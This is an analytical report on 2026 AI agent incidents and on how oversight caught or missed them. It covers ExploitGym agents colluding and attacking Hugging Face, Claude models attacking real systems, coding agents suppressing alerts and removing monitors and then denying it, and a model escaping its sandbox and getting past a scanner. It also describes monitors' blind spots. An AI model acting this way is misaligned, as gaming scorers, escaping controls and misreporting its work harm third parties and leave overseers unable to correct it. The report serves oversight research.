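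To limit computation, they first ran eight continuations from each of several points five or ten steps apart, then searched more closely wherever success fell sharply. This still took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, including about 55 used to test the answers of AI judges. The larger model's runs averaged only 61 steps. For the 600-step overnight run, the first pass alone would take about 530 continuations, each with roughly 300 steps left. In simulations based on the measured results, even the full search found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

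The decisive steps rarely looked like mistakes. In the larger model's runs, 81% of these steps were read-only actions, and most came before the agent had changed any code. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. Nine of 32 continuations succeeded when started just before that search, compared with none of 32 when started just after it.

Four OpenAI models that judged the larger model's failed runs named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. This comparison is harsh because the decisive step is uncertain. A fairer test measured the agent's success rate just before and after each step the judges named. The estimated rate didn't drop at 64 of 95 steps, though the test could have missed small drops. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. They gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, so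 asking both would add little. One human annotator labelled some of the same runs, and the estimated success rate didn't drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested from those labels.

Placing a failure at the wrong step can be worse than not locating it at all. Shen and colleagues calculated from their measurements that restarting at the best measured point would raise success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting wherever a judge saw a mistake would lower it by three to eight percentage points, partly because the judges would interrupt runs that were going to succeed. When the researchers actually restarted the agent, 39% of the new runs succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the original runs had continued.

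### When the environment cannot be restored

The researchers repeated each run's recorded commands in a fresh, isolated copy of the software and compared the results with the original at every step. They could reconstruct 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that changed each time, so the researchers could not be sure they had restored the same situation.

An agent working on live systems is harder to restart. By the morning after the overnight run, the database would have changed and the colleague might have a new password. Every continuation that reproduced the failure would copy real customer records again. Simulated tool responses, like the ones OpenAI uses to test new models, would avoid both problems, but the failure rates would apply to the real run only if the agent didn't notice the simulation.

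### Failures with no decisive step

Some failures have no decisive step because the risk builds up gradually. Suppose the failure rate is 10% at the start and then rises to 25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and finally 100%. Each step adds 15 points, so blaming any one of them would be arbitrary. Shen and colleagues measure how far a single step dominates:

$$C=\frac{\text{largest rise in the failure rate at one step}}{\text{sum of all the rises}}$$

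For the gradual run, $C$ is 15/90, or about 0.17. In the earlier example, if the rate started at 2% and the run eventually failed, the rises total 98 points and $C$ is 57/98, or about 0.58. The researchers call a failure a "cliff" if $C$ is at least 0.5 and "erosion" if it is lower. They classified 30 of the larger model's 47 failures and 40 of the smaller model's 60 as erosion.

The objection applies to about two thirds of these failures. Some of the erosion may come from the experiment itself, since later restarts had fewer steps left and 31% of the larger model's continuations ran out of steps. But when the researchers gave ten of the larger model's runs the full number of steps after each restart, eight kept the same classification.

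For gradual failures, it is more useful to look for a point of no return, which Shen and colleagues define as the earliest step from which they can be confident that the chance of success stays below 15%. They found one in each of the larger model's 47 failures, a median of six steps after the decisive step. A running risk estimate like the one in TRACES could show a gradual rise with much less computation, but it is a learned prediction, not a count of what the agent did.

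Erosion is less of a problem for someone who wants to stop a violation. The agent used the password at one definite step, however gradually the risk rose overnight, and blocking that step would have protected the records. Explaining why the agent reached that step may involve many others.

### Evidence about individual actions

*A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* includes the decisive step in its definition of misalignment. An agent is misaligned if a different action would have prevented the run from failing and it chose the wrong one because it was pursuing a generic goal instead of its assigned role. A record of the run can provide evidence for the first condition, but it often can't establish the second, which depends on why the agent acted as it did.

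The paper's method, Agentic Evidence Attribution, analyses the record of a team's work to identify which actions helped or harmed the task, then gives the agents feedback suited to their roles. In one version, the model running the team reviews its own work. The other uses a separate model with four billion parameters, trained to do the review.

The separate model identified the responsible agent in 60.8% of Who&When runs and the decisive step in 32.7%. Its training reward may help explain the gap, since 40% of the weight was for identifying the agent and none was specifically for identifying the step. Some of its training data also came from Who&When, which may have given it an advantage on this test.

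Feedback from the separate model reduced the failure rate of teams running on GPT-4o by an average of 7.1 percentage points across four benchmarks, compared with 0.5 for self-review and 0.2 for trying again without feedback. The self-reviewing model tended to rate its own actions highly even when the team had failed. But the better results don't prove that the feedback identified the step where the failure began, since a good suggestion can help a team even if it targets a different step.

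The tasks were programming, data analysis, science and mathematics problems, so many of the failures may be ordinary mistakes under the narrow definition of misalignment. The paper suggests that if better evidence repairs a failed run, the agent lacked information, and if it doesn't, the agent more likely lacked ability. This test could help a supervisor decide whether an agent was able to comply. However, the separate model's feedback includes a proposed correction, which may supply the missing ability.

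### Finding the stage of training

OpenAI tracks misalignment flags across the steps of reinforcement learning to spot new behaviours and regressions. It uses the flags to investigate how training contributes to these behaviours and to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Its account includes no figures and no example of a behaviour whose origin the company found this way.

The number of flags can rise because the training tasks changed, even if the model hasn't become more misaligned. It can also fall because the model has learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, on the same tasks rules out the first cause but not the second. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints of o3 this way to measure the rise in its references to being tested. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied Anthropic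 models that developed broader misalignment as they learned to reward hack.

A developer could also combine checkpoints with resampling by giving each checkpoint the first 411 steps of the overnight run and counting how often it uses the password. If the habit appeared once and stayed, repeated halving would find the first checkpoint with the habit among 1,000 after testing about ten. But if the rate rose only from 1% to 3%, the developer would need about 770 runs per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate rose gradually, the habit would have no single checkpoint as its starting point.

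The checkpoint at which a tendency first appears shows when it began but doesn't identify the cause. To test a suspected cause, a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and train again without a particular environment, or with a different reward. Wen and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with seven-billion-parameter models. Their control experiment rewarded true correctness, and the results pointed to the original reward as a cause. Repeating a large training run for every suspected environment would cost far more.

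Tracing a tendency to particular data is even harder, because at least part of the cause can lie in steps that look harmless, as the "phantom transfer" result showed.

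## What the oversight in place caught and missed in real incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents in 2026, which they later tried to trace back to training. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to an attack on another company, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the oldest of its four cases.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a target program. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that the agent could use only one specified flaw and that any other approach would fail. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

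About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They started leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied them with software, and also used it to reach the internet. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. These agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and took some private data.

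METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version did not. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that none of this improved the agents' scores.

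Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. Since OpenAI set the budgets, this is some evidence that longer runs are riskier in themselves, although an agent with an impossible task is also more likely to use up its budget.

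The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do at full strength. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it had mostly used them on internal coding and not on research work like this. That left the network restrictions and ordinary security monitoring, which watches machines and accounts and knows nothing about what an agent is trying to do. OpenAI still received several warnings:

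| Date | What people or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July problems did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run could continue |
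| 5 July | An alert followed the software server's crash, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, which wiped the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected its agents to the attack on 20 July |

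The June warning is the hardest to excuse, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also singles it out. The responders found the message board and knew which test the agents came from, so they had most of the facts two weeks before the attack. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out started later. But if OpenAI had asked why its agents were cooperating, it would have had a good reason not to restart the tests on 7 July.

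Even the alert of 19 July came from a separate set of actions against OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had therefore detected the attack, locked the agents out and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. By then, twelve days had passed since the agents regained internet access, and about eight weeks since the sighting in May.

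This chronology relies largely on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the formal review period was 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. METR's remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

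The investigators also found that the record was partly unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made some of their tools return false output. These were small, obvious tests of a method for fooling the scorer, and METR found no sign that the agents were trying to fool people. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true, since a log can accurately record a false output, but someone reading that log would still get the wrong idea of what the agent did.

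### What OpenAI found when it looked back at training

After the incident, OpenAI went back over millions of training and test runs with monitors it had improved for this purpose. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time, and received a positive reward.

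This incident shows the problem with rewarding results, because the reward also reinforced a step nobody wanted. OpenAI says it can't ensure that all its training tasks are solvable in the intended way, because with so many tasks, some end up with small faults.

The review also found that agents sometimes improvised channels to communicate during training, even when they had no tool for it. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of this communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with agents on other tasks, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the increase. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

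The records contained evidence of where the behaviour came from, and monitors could find it once OpenAI knew what to look for. But the evidence is correlational, and OpenAI hasn't reported retraining the model without the faulty tasks to see if the behaviour disappears.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents, and it later found a fourth. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, a Claude model was given a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a flag from a target machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

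Anthropic describes what the models did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This happened in four separate runs.
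- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

The seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody noticed anything at the time. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most, automated monitors only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. At the 0.2% sampling rate mentioned earlier, the sample had about a 1.2% chance of including any of the six runs behind the first three incidents.

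The first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find those transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which Claude also had access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The overlooked set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. The scan missed this incident because it never covered the transcript, not because a monitor misjudged it.

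Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of subagents. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A method that finds each such incident half the time would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. The first stage also selected for internet access, so the search could have missed misbehaviour that stayed inside a test environment. For instance, an agent that falsified its results without going online would probably not have reached the second stage.

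### A fast catch in September

In September, monitoring flagged an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing the case three minutes later. This was well inside the goal OpenAI had set in August of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning.

Coverage had changed a great deal since July. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories" among the measures protecting its internal work on Astra and similar models. The contrast between 18 minutes and 12 days suggests that a lack of coverage was a large part of the problem in July.

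This is only one case, however, and OpenAI had also tightened its network controls and its procedures for responding to alerts. The September behaviour may also have been easier to recognise. One fast catch is not enough to estimate the monitor's recall.

### Coding agents that weakened the monitoring

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents weakened misalignment monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* gives the details.

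A researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in Slack and told it not to post anything there. When the monitor for this work stalled, the agent first decided that the ban on messages didn't apply to automatic safety alerts. Its subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them. The agent truthfully told the researcher that it had sent no messages, but this was badly misleading because it didn't mention the suppressed alerts.

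In the second case, a user asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system for running models from an existing example, without changing the user's tools. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it weakened that instruction, saying only to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the example. Both agents then treated the weaker wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. Astra reported that the work was finished and, when the user asked directly, denied removing the monitor.

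The second case resembles the teams of agents that Shen and colleagues studied, where constraints got lost when a manager divided up the work. The loss would be hard to see in any one message, because "as appropriate" is a normal phrase in an instruction. To notice it, a monitor would have to compare the original rule, the weakened version and the resulting code. But a simple check for whether the new system had a monitor would also have caught the problem, without judging the agents' intentions.

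OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity grade, P0, the only one that immediately pages its security team. Its systems didn't automatically stop either run. Help Net Security doesn't report who first noticed the cases or how long that took. The lower grades are understandable if OpenAI grades incidents by immediate danger, since neither agent was attacking anything. But removing a monitor can hide whatever happens next, so the damage is hard to judge at the time of removal.

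OpenAI already required Auto-Review for all internal Codex use. This is a second model that reviews actions needing special permission before the agent carries them out. OpenAI expected it to block attempts to get round security measures, and has now given it specific instructions about misalignment monitoring. Auto-Review may have reviewed the harmful changes and wrongly allowed them, or the changes may never have reached it because they didn't need special permission.

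OpenAI had seen several other cases in which an agent started a new system with monitoring switched off. The company's monitors continued to watch the agent but not the new system. OpenAI plans to require evidence of adequate monitoring for every type of work, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement.

### Sorting the causes

A failure of oversight can have four causes. No monitor may have been watching, or somebody may have received a warning and not acted on it. A monitor may have read the evidence and judged it wrongly. Or the behaviour may have been something nobody had thought to look for. The incidents mostly involve more than one of these:

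| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's four cases | Two coding agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coverage | Reasoning monitors not used on this test | Most transcripts unread; one set left out of the first search | Systems started by agents could run unmonitored |
| Warning not acted on | May, June and early July | Reviewers dismissed some correct flags on training tasks | Findings recorded, but alerts reached nobody |
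| Wrong judgement by a monitor | None known at the time | A later test on the Mythos 5 record | Possible, if Auto-Review saw the changes |
| Behaviour nobody had looked for | Agents on separate tasks cooperating | Attacks on real systems described as simulated | Agents removing monitoring during routine work |

The September case doesn't appear because the monitoring worked.

Missing coverage is the clearest cause of the misses, but we can learn little from it about whether supervision can recognise misalignment. It matters to the premise about reading, because companies sample records partly to avoid the cost of reviewing them all. But an AI monitor could have read every ExploitGym transcript while the test was running, and OpenAI has since decided that such monitoring is worth paying for.

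Unheeded warnings are also mainly an organisational problem. Signals before the Hugging Face attack went unheeded, and Anthropic reports that its monitors sometimes correctly flagged training tasks that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms. The faulty tasks then stayed in training longer, and Anthropic suspects that flaws like these contributed to its incidents. By spring it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and when it froze all changes for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use.

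In February, Anthropic staff noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks. This is a rare public example of a developer finding when in training a problem began and acting on it.

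The other two causes are directly relevant to the claim. The best evidence of a wrong judgement is the Mythos 5 record that misled Anthropic's monitor. This happened in a test after the event, so the monitor didn't let the real attack through. The October cases may also be wrong judgements, depending on what information Auto-Review received.

The evidence that nobody had looked for the behaviour is stronger. Anthropic's pre-release audits didn't reveal that Mythos 5 could behave this badly. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and contained signs of both simulation and reality. When OpenAI later reviewed training, it found cheating and unauthorised communication that its earlier checks hadn't flagged. Both companies have since added tests for what went wrong. These cases only partly support the premise about short tests, because the earlier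 tests often needed unusual situations, not just longer runs.

These incidents don't show how often oversight catches or misses misalignment. The table includes only incidents that people found, so it would omit a case that a monitor wrongly passed and nobody later checked. Gaps in monitoring coverage could look more important than they are because companies can find them just by checking which monitors were switched on.

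### Misconfiguration, obedience or misalignment

These incidents give good support to the rival view that bad configuration and unclear instructions cause most failures. Anthropic's partner left internet access open, but Claude's prompts said it had none, which gave it some reason to doubt that the systems it found were real. The prompts also didn't say what was off limits. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving agents the instructions and software that its customers use could cut their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by more than 99%.

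A related explanation is that the models obeyed instructions too literally. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just…* attributes this view to two commentators, Stamos and Woodward, and argues against it. The GPT-6.1 Sol case fits the view best, because the agent extended a ban on posting messages to safety alerts. But the agent had first interpreted the instruction correctly, and its subagent had agreed, so the wording did allow a sensible interpretation.

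In the Hugging Face attack, agents looked for ways to make a forbidden solution appear legitimate, which literal obedience explains poorly. Their instructions restricted each agent to one flaw in one program, so an agent that followed them too closely would have kept trying that flaw or reported that the task was impossible. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope. It also had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time. The models classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

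The post attributes the incident to the models gaming the grader. It cites experiments in which OpenAI models that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, but not yet safety training, became more likely to favor the grader's preferences when they conflicted with the user's or developer's. The post acknowledges that this doesn't prove what caused the incident. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI…* gives a similar explanation and calls the pattern "score-seeking", in which a model tries to score well on whatever is grading its current actions, regardless of instructions or side effects.

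Anthropic changed its explanation of its own cases. In July it called them closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. By 31 August it blamed a failure of operational security and two problems in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Its fuller assessment kept both problems but called them "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Anthropic conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

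A comparison between models supports the revised diagnosis. Anthropic tested several models in a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The faulty setup can't explain the difference because it was the same for every model. However, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems.

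The company also tested whether faulty training could produce such behaviour. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating, then put it through simulated incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems, while the same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree. This shows that rewarding cheating can cause similar behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples of this reasoning in training runs, but they didn't become more common as training went on.

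OpenAI attributed the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Some critics find this explanation too comfortable. OpenAI said that early signals "could" have led to a faster response, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the word should have been "should". It also argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the attack, and raises a concern about OpenAI describing its production safeguards as reducing misalignment. The concern is fair where a safeguard only blocks an action, because the model may still be inclined to try it somewhere less protected.

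It also matters whether a model that behaves this way can be trusted to monitor others. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI…* expects an ordinary score-seeking model to report misbehaviour when asked to monitor others, but notes that nobody knows whether the model behind the attack would have reported it or helped hide it. METR couldn't test this because OpenAI had shut that model down. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to analyse the transcripts and didn't catch it lying, but Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first may have made it sound too serious, partly because the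 other agents on the message board had approved the change.

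## How newer oversight methods did when tested on real failures

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested several of their newer oversight methods on real failures. The results are mostly encouraging, but nearly all come from the company that built the method, and few include a detection rate.

### Four kinds of test, from weakest to strongest

Invented failures give the weakest evidence. Researchers tell an agent to misbehave, or plant a violation in its record, and see if a monitor notices. They can make thousands of cases and calculate recall, because they know about every one. But a monitor may do well on failures its designers imagined and badly on others. Diario TI reports that OpenAI tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts as well as recorded incidents. To test its containment, OpenAI also has its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are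 supposed to be isolated from.

A replay test runs a monitor on a recorded or reconstructed failure to see whether the monitor would have caught it. If developers give the monitor the old record, the agent's behaviour stays the same, but the test can't show how the agent would have responded to an intervention. If they rerun the agent in the same situation, the monitor can intervene, but the agent may not misbehave again. Either way, developers can replay only the failures somebody found, and they have usually studied those failures while improving the monitor.

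Comparing a monitor's flags with what staff reported reduces this problem, provided the monitor processed the work before the monitor's builders saw the reports. But the comparison covers only misbehaviour that staff noticed.

Live detection is the strongest test because the monitor has to pick out an unknown failure from a large amount of harmless work, early enough for someone to act. However, it can't measure recall. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures can take a long time to appear. It adds that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company learns less about what the model would have done otherwise.

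### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods had misbehaved during limited, monitored use inside the company, in ways that existing tests had not captured. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

In one case, the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for submissions on GitHub. Its sandbox was designed to block outside access, so it searched for a weakness, found one after an hour and posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it,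 including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to submit to GitHub, which fits the rival view that unclear instructions cause most failures, but they don't explain why it spent an hour getting out of a sandbox. OpenAI says earlier models were less persistent and gave up on the public submission. A test that only checked whether anything had reached GitHub would have passed those models, even if they had tried to get out of the sandbox.

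In the other case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on. It tried to get them from the system that evaluated submissions, but a security scanner blocked the attempt. The model then took a series of steps that each looked acceptable and together got past the scanner. OpenAI doesn't report whether the model obtained the solutions.

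The case shows that a check on single actions can fail. It is weaker evidence that a monitor needs to see the whole trajectory, because the model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. Any one of those comments would have been enough for a monitor to raise an alarm, but a model that didn't disclose what it was doing would be harder to catch.

### Four changes and a rerun

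OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made four changes before restoring limited access:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in later use.
- It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, and to remember instructions better in long runs.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session. The user then examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false.
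- It made long sessions, including the monitor's interventions, easier for users to inspect.

The blogger thezvi doubts that forgetting was the real problem, because he finds it hard to believe the model forgot that it wasn't supposed to escape. The scanner case supports him, since the model described its own evasion as it went. He also complains that OpenAI never explains why its earlier system caught the failures only afterwards, or how the new one would catch behaviour nobody has anticipated. More broadly, he objects that the safeguards limit the damage but leave the tendency in place. That is a good reason not to call the model aligned, but it doesn't count against the monitor, which OpenAI added to catch such attempts, not to remove the tendency behind them.

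To test the new safeguards, OpenAI put the model back into "a small set" of the environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI reports that the ones they missed were all low severity. It doesn't give the number of environments, the number of actions caught or missed, or the false alarm rate. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt users less, so false alarms were probably common.

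OpenAI also warns that the model won't necessarily repeat a misaligned action in a rerun, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. This could make an already small test set much smaller. If OpenAI reran ten environments once each and the model misbehaved again in three, the monitor would have only three chances to catch anything. A monitor with 50% recall would catch all three about one time in eight.

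OpenAI describes three of the misses. In one, the model started another copy of the coding agent with its permission checks turned off, although it could have done the job with them on. In another, it found that something it had been using was gone, logged in to the same user's other machines without good reason, and tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. In the third, many of its processes were stuck, so it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

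At least two of these look mild partly because something else stopped the model. Access controls kept it out of the other employees' machines, and a timeout saved the running processes. If OpenAI graded severity by the damage done, a "low severity" rating doesn't mean that the monitor would catch the same actions when they succeed. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but the same safeguards would have had to detect it.

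### Replaying the Hugging Face attack

In October, OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the real incident, OpenAI took about twelve days to realise what its agents were doing. According to The Tribune, OpenAI believes the warning would have given its responders time to interrupt the agents well before they reached outside services. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation.

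OpenAI improved the monitors after the attack, when it already knew that agents might cooperate through a message board and break out to look for a scorer. A monitor adjusted with those facts in mind should catch the same attack, so catching it is a minimum requirement. Developers could reduce the effect of hindsight by withholding some recorded incidents from the people who tune the monitor, then testing it on those incidents. The live catch in September is better evidence because the monitor was running before anyone knew about that failure, although the failure also involved an agent reaching the internet from an isolated environment.

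The attack is also easier to detect than most misalignment because it involves many agents. If each escaping agent has an independent 5% chance of triggering an alert, 100 agents have a more than 99% chance of triggering at least one. The same monitor would miss a single agent 95% of the time. An alert within half an hour is more impressive if only a few agents had escaped by then, but it would still give little evidence of how well the monitor would catch a lone agent like the one in the overnight case.

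A timely alert helps only if somebody responds to it. In June, responders had already traced suspicious activity to the same test and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) divides the company's plans into security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The replay mainly tested monitoring.

They might also have been at home, because OpenAI sends most of its alerts, including those from evaluations like the one behind the attack, only during working hours. An alert raised at six on a Friday evening and held until nine on Monday would be delayed by 63 hours, about twice the margin in the replay. Automatic pauses, which OpenAI already uses for some critical alerts and plans to extend to unanswered ones, would close this gap.

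A replay also tests the monitor only on the agents that failed in July, and a newer model might carry out the same attack and write less about it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents in the incident. When monitors flag a training run, OpenAI doesn't lower its reward or remove it from training. Doing either would make the problem worse by directly rewarding the model for learning to escape the monitors.

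### Comparing a monitor with employees' reports

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents, introduced earlier in 2026, faced a test that relied less on hindsight. AiNews reports that the monitor, based on GPT-5.4, reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and identified every incident employees had reported. It also outperformed employee reporting.

This is a useful minimum standard, because a monitor that missed what busy employees noticed would clearly be inadequate. But it is a low one, because people tend to report failures that are obvious or get in their way, and those are probably easy for a monitor to catch too. The overnight programmer would have reported nothing, since her tests passed and the agent's message didn't mention the password.

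A monitor can catch every misaligned run that employees reported and still miss most of the misaligned runs. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there are 100 misaligned runs, 20 blatant and 80 subtle. Employees report ten of the blatant runs and none of the subtle ones. The monitor catches all 20 blatant runs and 20 of the 80 subtle ones. It has a perfect score on the ten runs employees reported, but its overall recall is only 40%.

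Sheahan's method for finding unknown failures has a similar limitation because it looks for signs of misbehaviour in how users respond to a chatbot. It needs a user who is present and reacts to what went wrong, and an agent working overnight has no such user until morning.

Comparing monitors with employees' reports also can't show how well the monitors would catch an agent that tries to evade them. An agent that hides its actions well enough to fool the monitor will probably fool the employee too, so the comparison won't include that case.

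### Automated approval on real actions

Anthropic has published more precise figures for auto mode, the automated approval system in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the system lets an agent read files and edit code inside its project without a check, but sends riskier actions, such as running commands, to an AI classifier. The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter, and a slower stage then reasons through any action the filter would block. In the overnight case, the agent could have opened a settings file unchecked at step 398, but the command that used the password at step 412 would have gone to the classifier.

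Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real actions from its employees' ordinary work. The second contained 52 real cases in which the agent overreached, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The third contained 1,000 invented attempts to send sensitive data outside the company.

| Version | False alarms on ordinary actions | Missed real overreaching actions | Missed invented data leaks |
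| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. The full system also missed real overreach three times as often as invented leaks. This fits the view that testing on invented failures makes a method look better than it is, but the two sets contain different kinds of action, which could also explain the difference.

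The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% figure may also be too low, because the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases when it tuned the fast filter and chose what information to show the classifier, so they are no longer a fully independent test.

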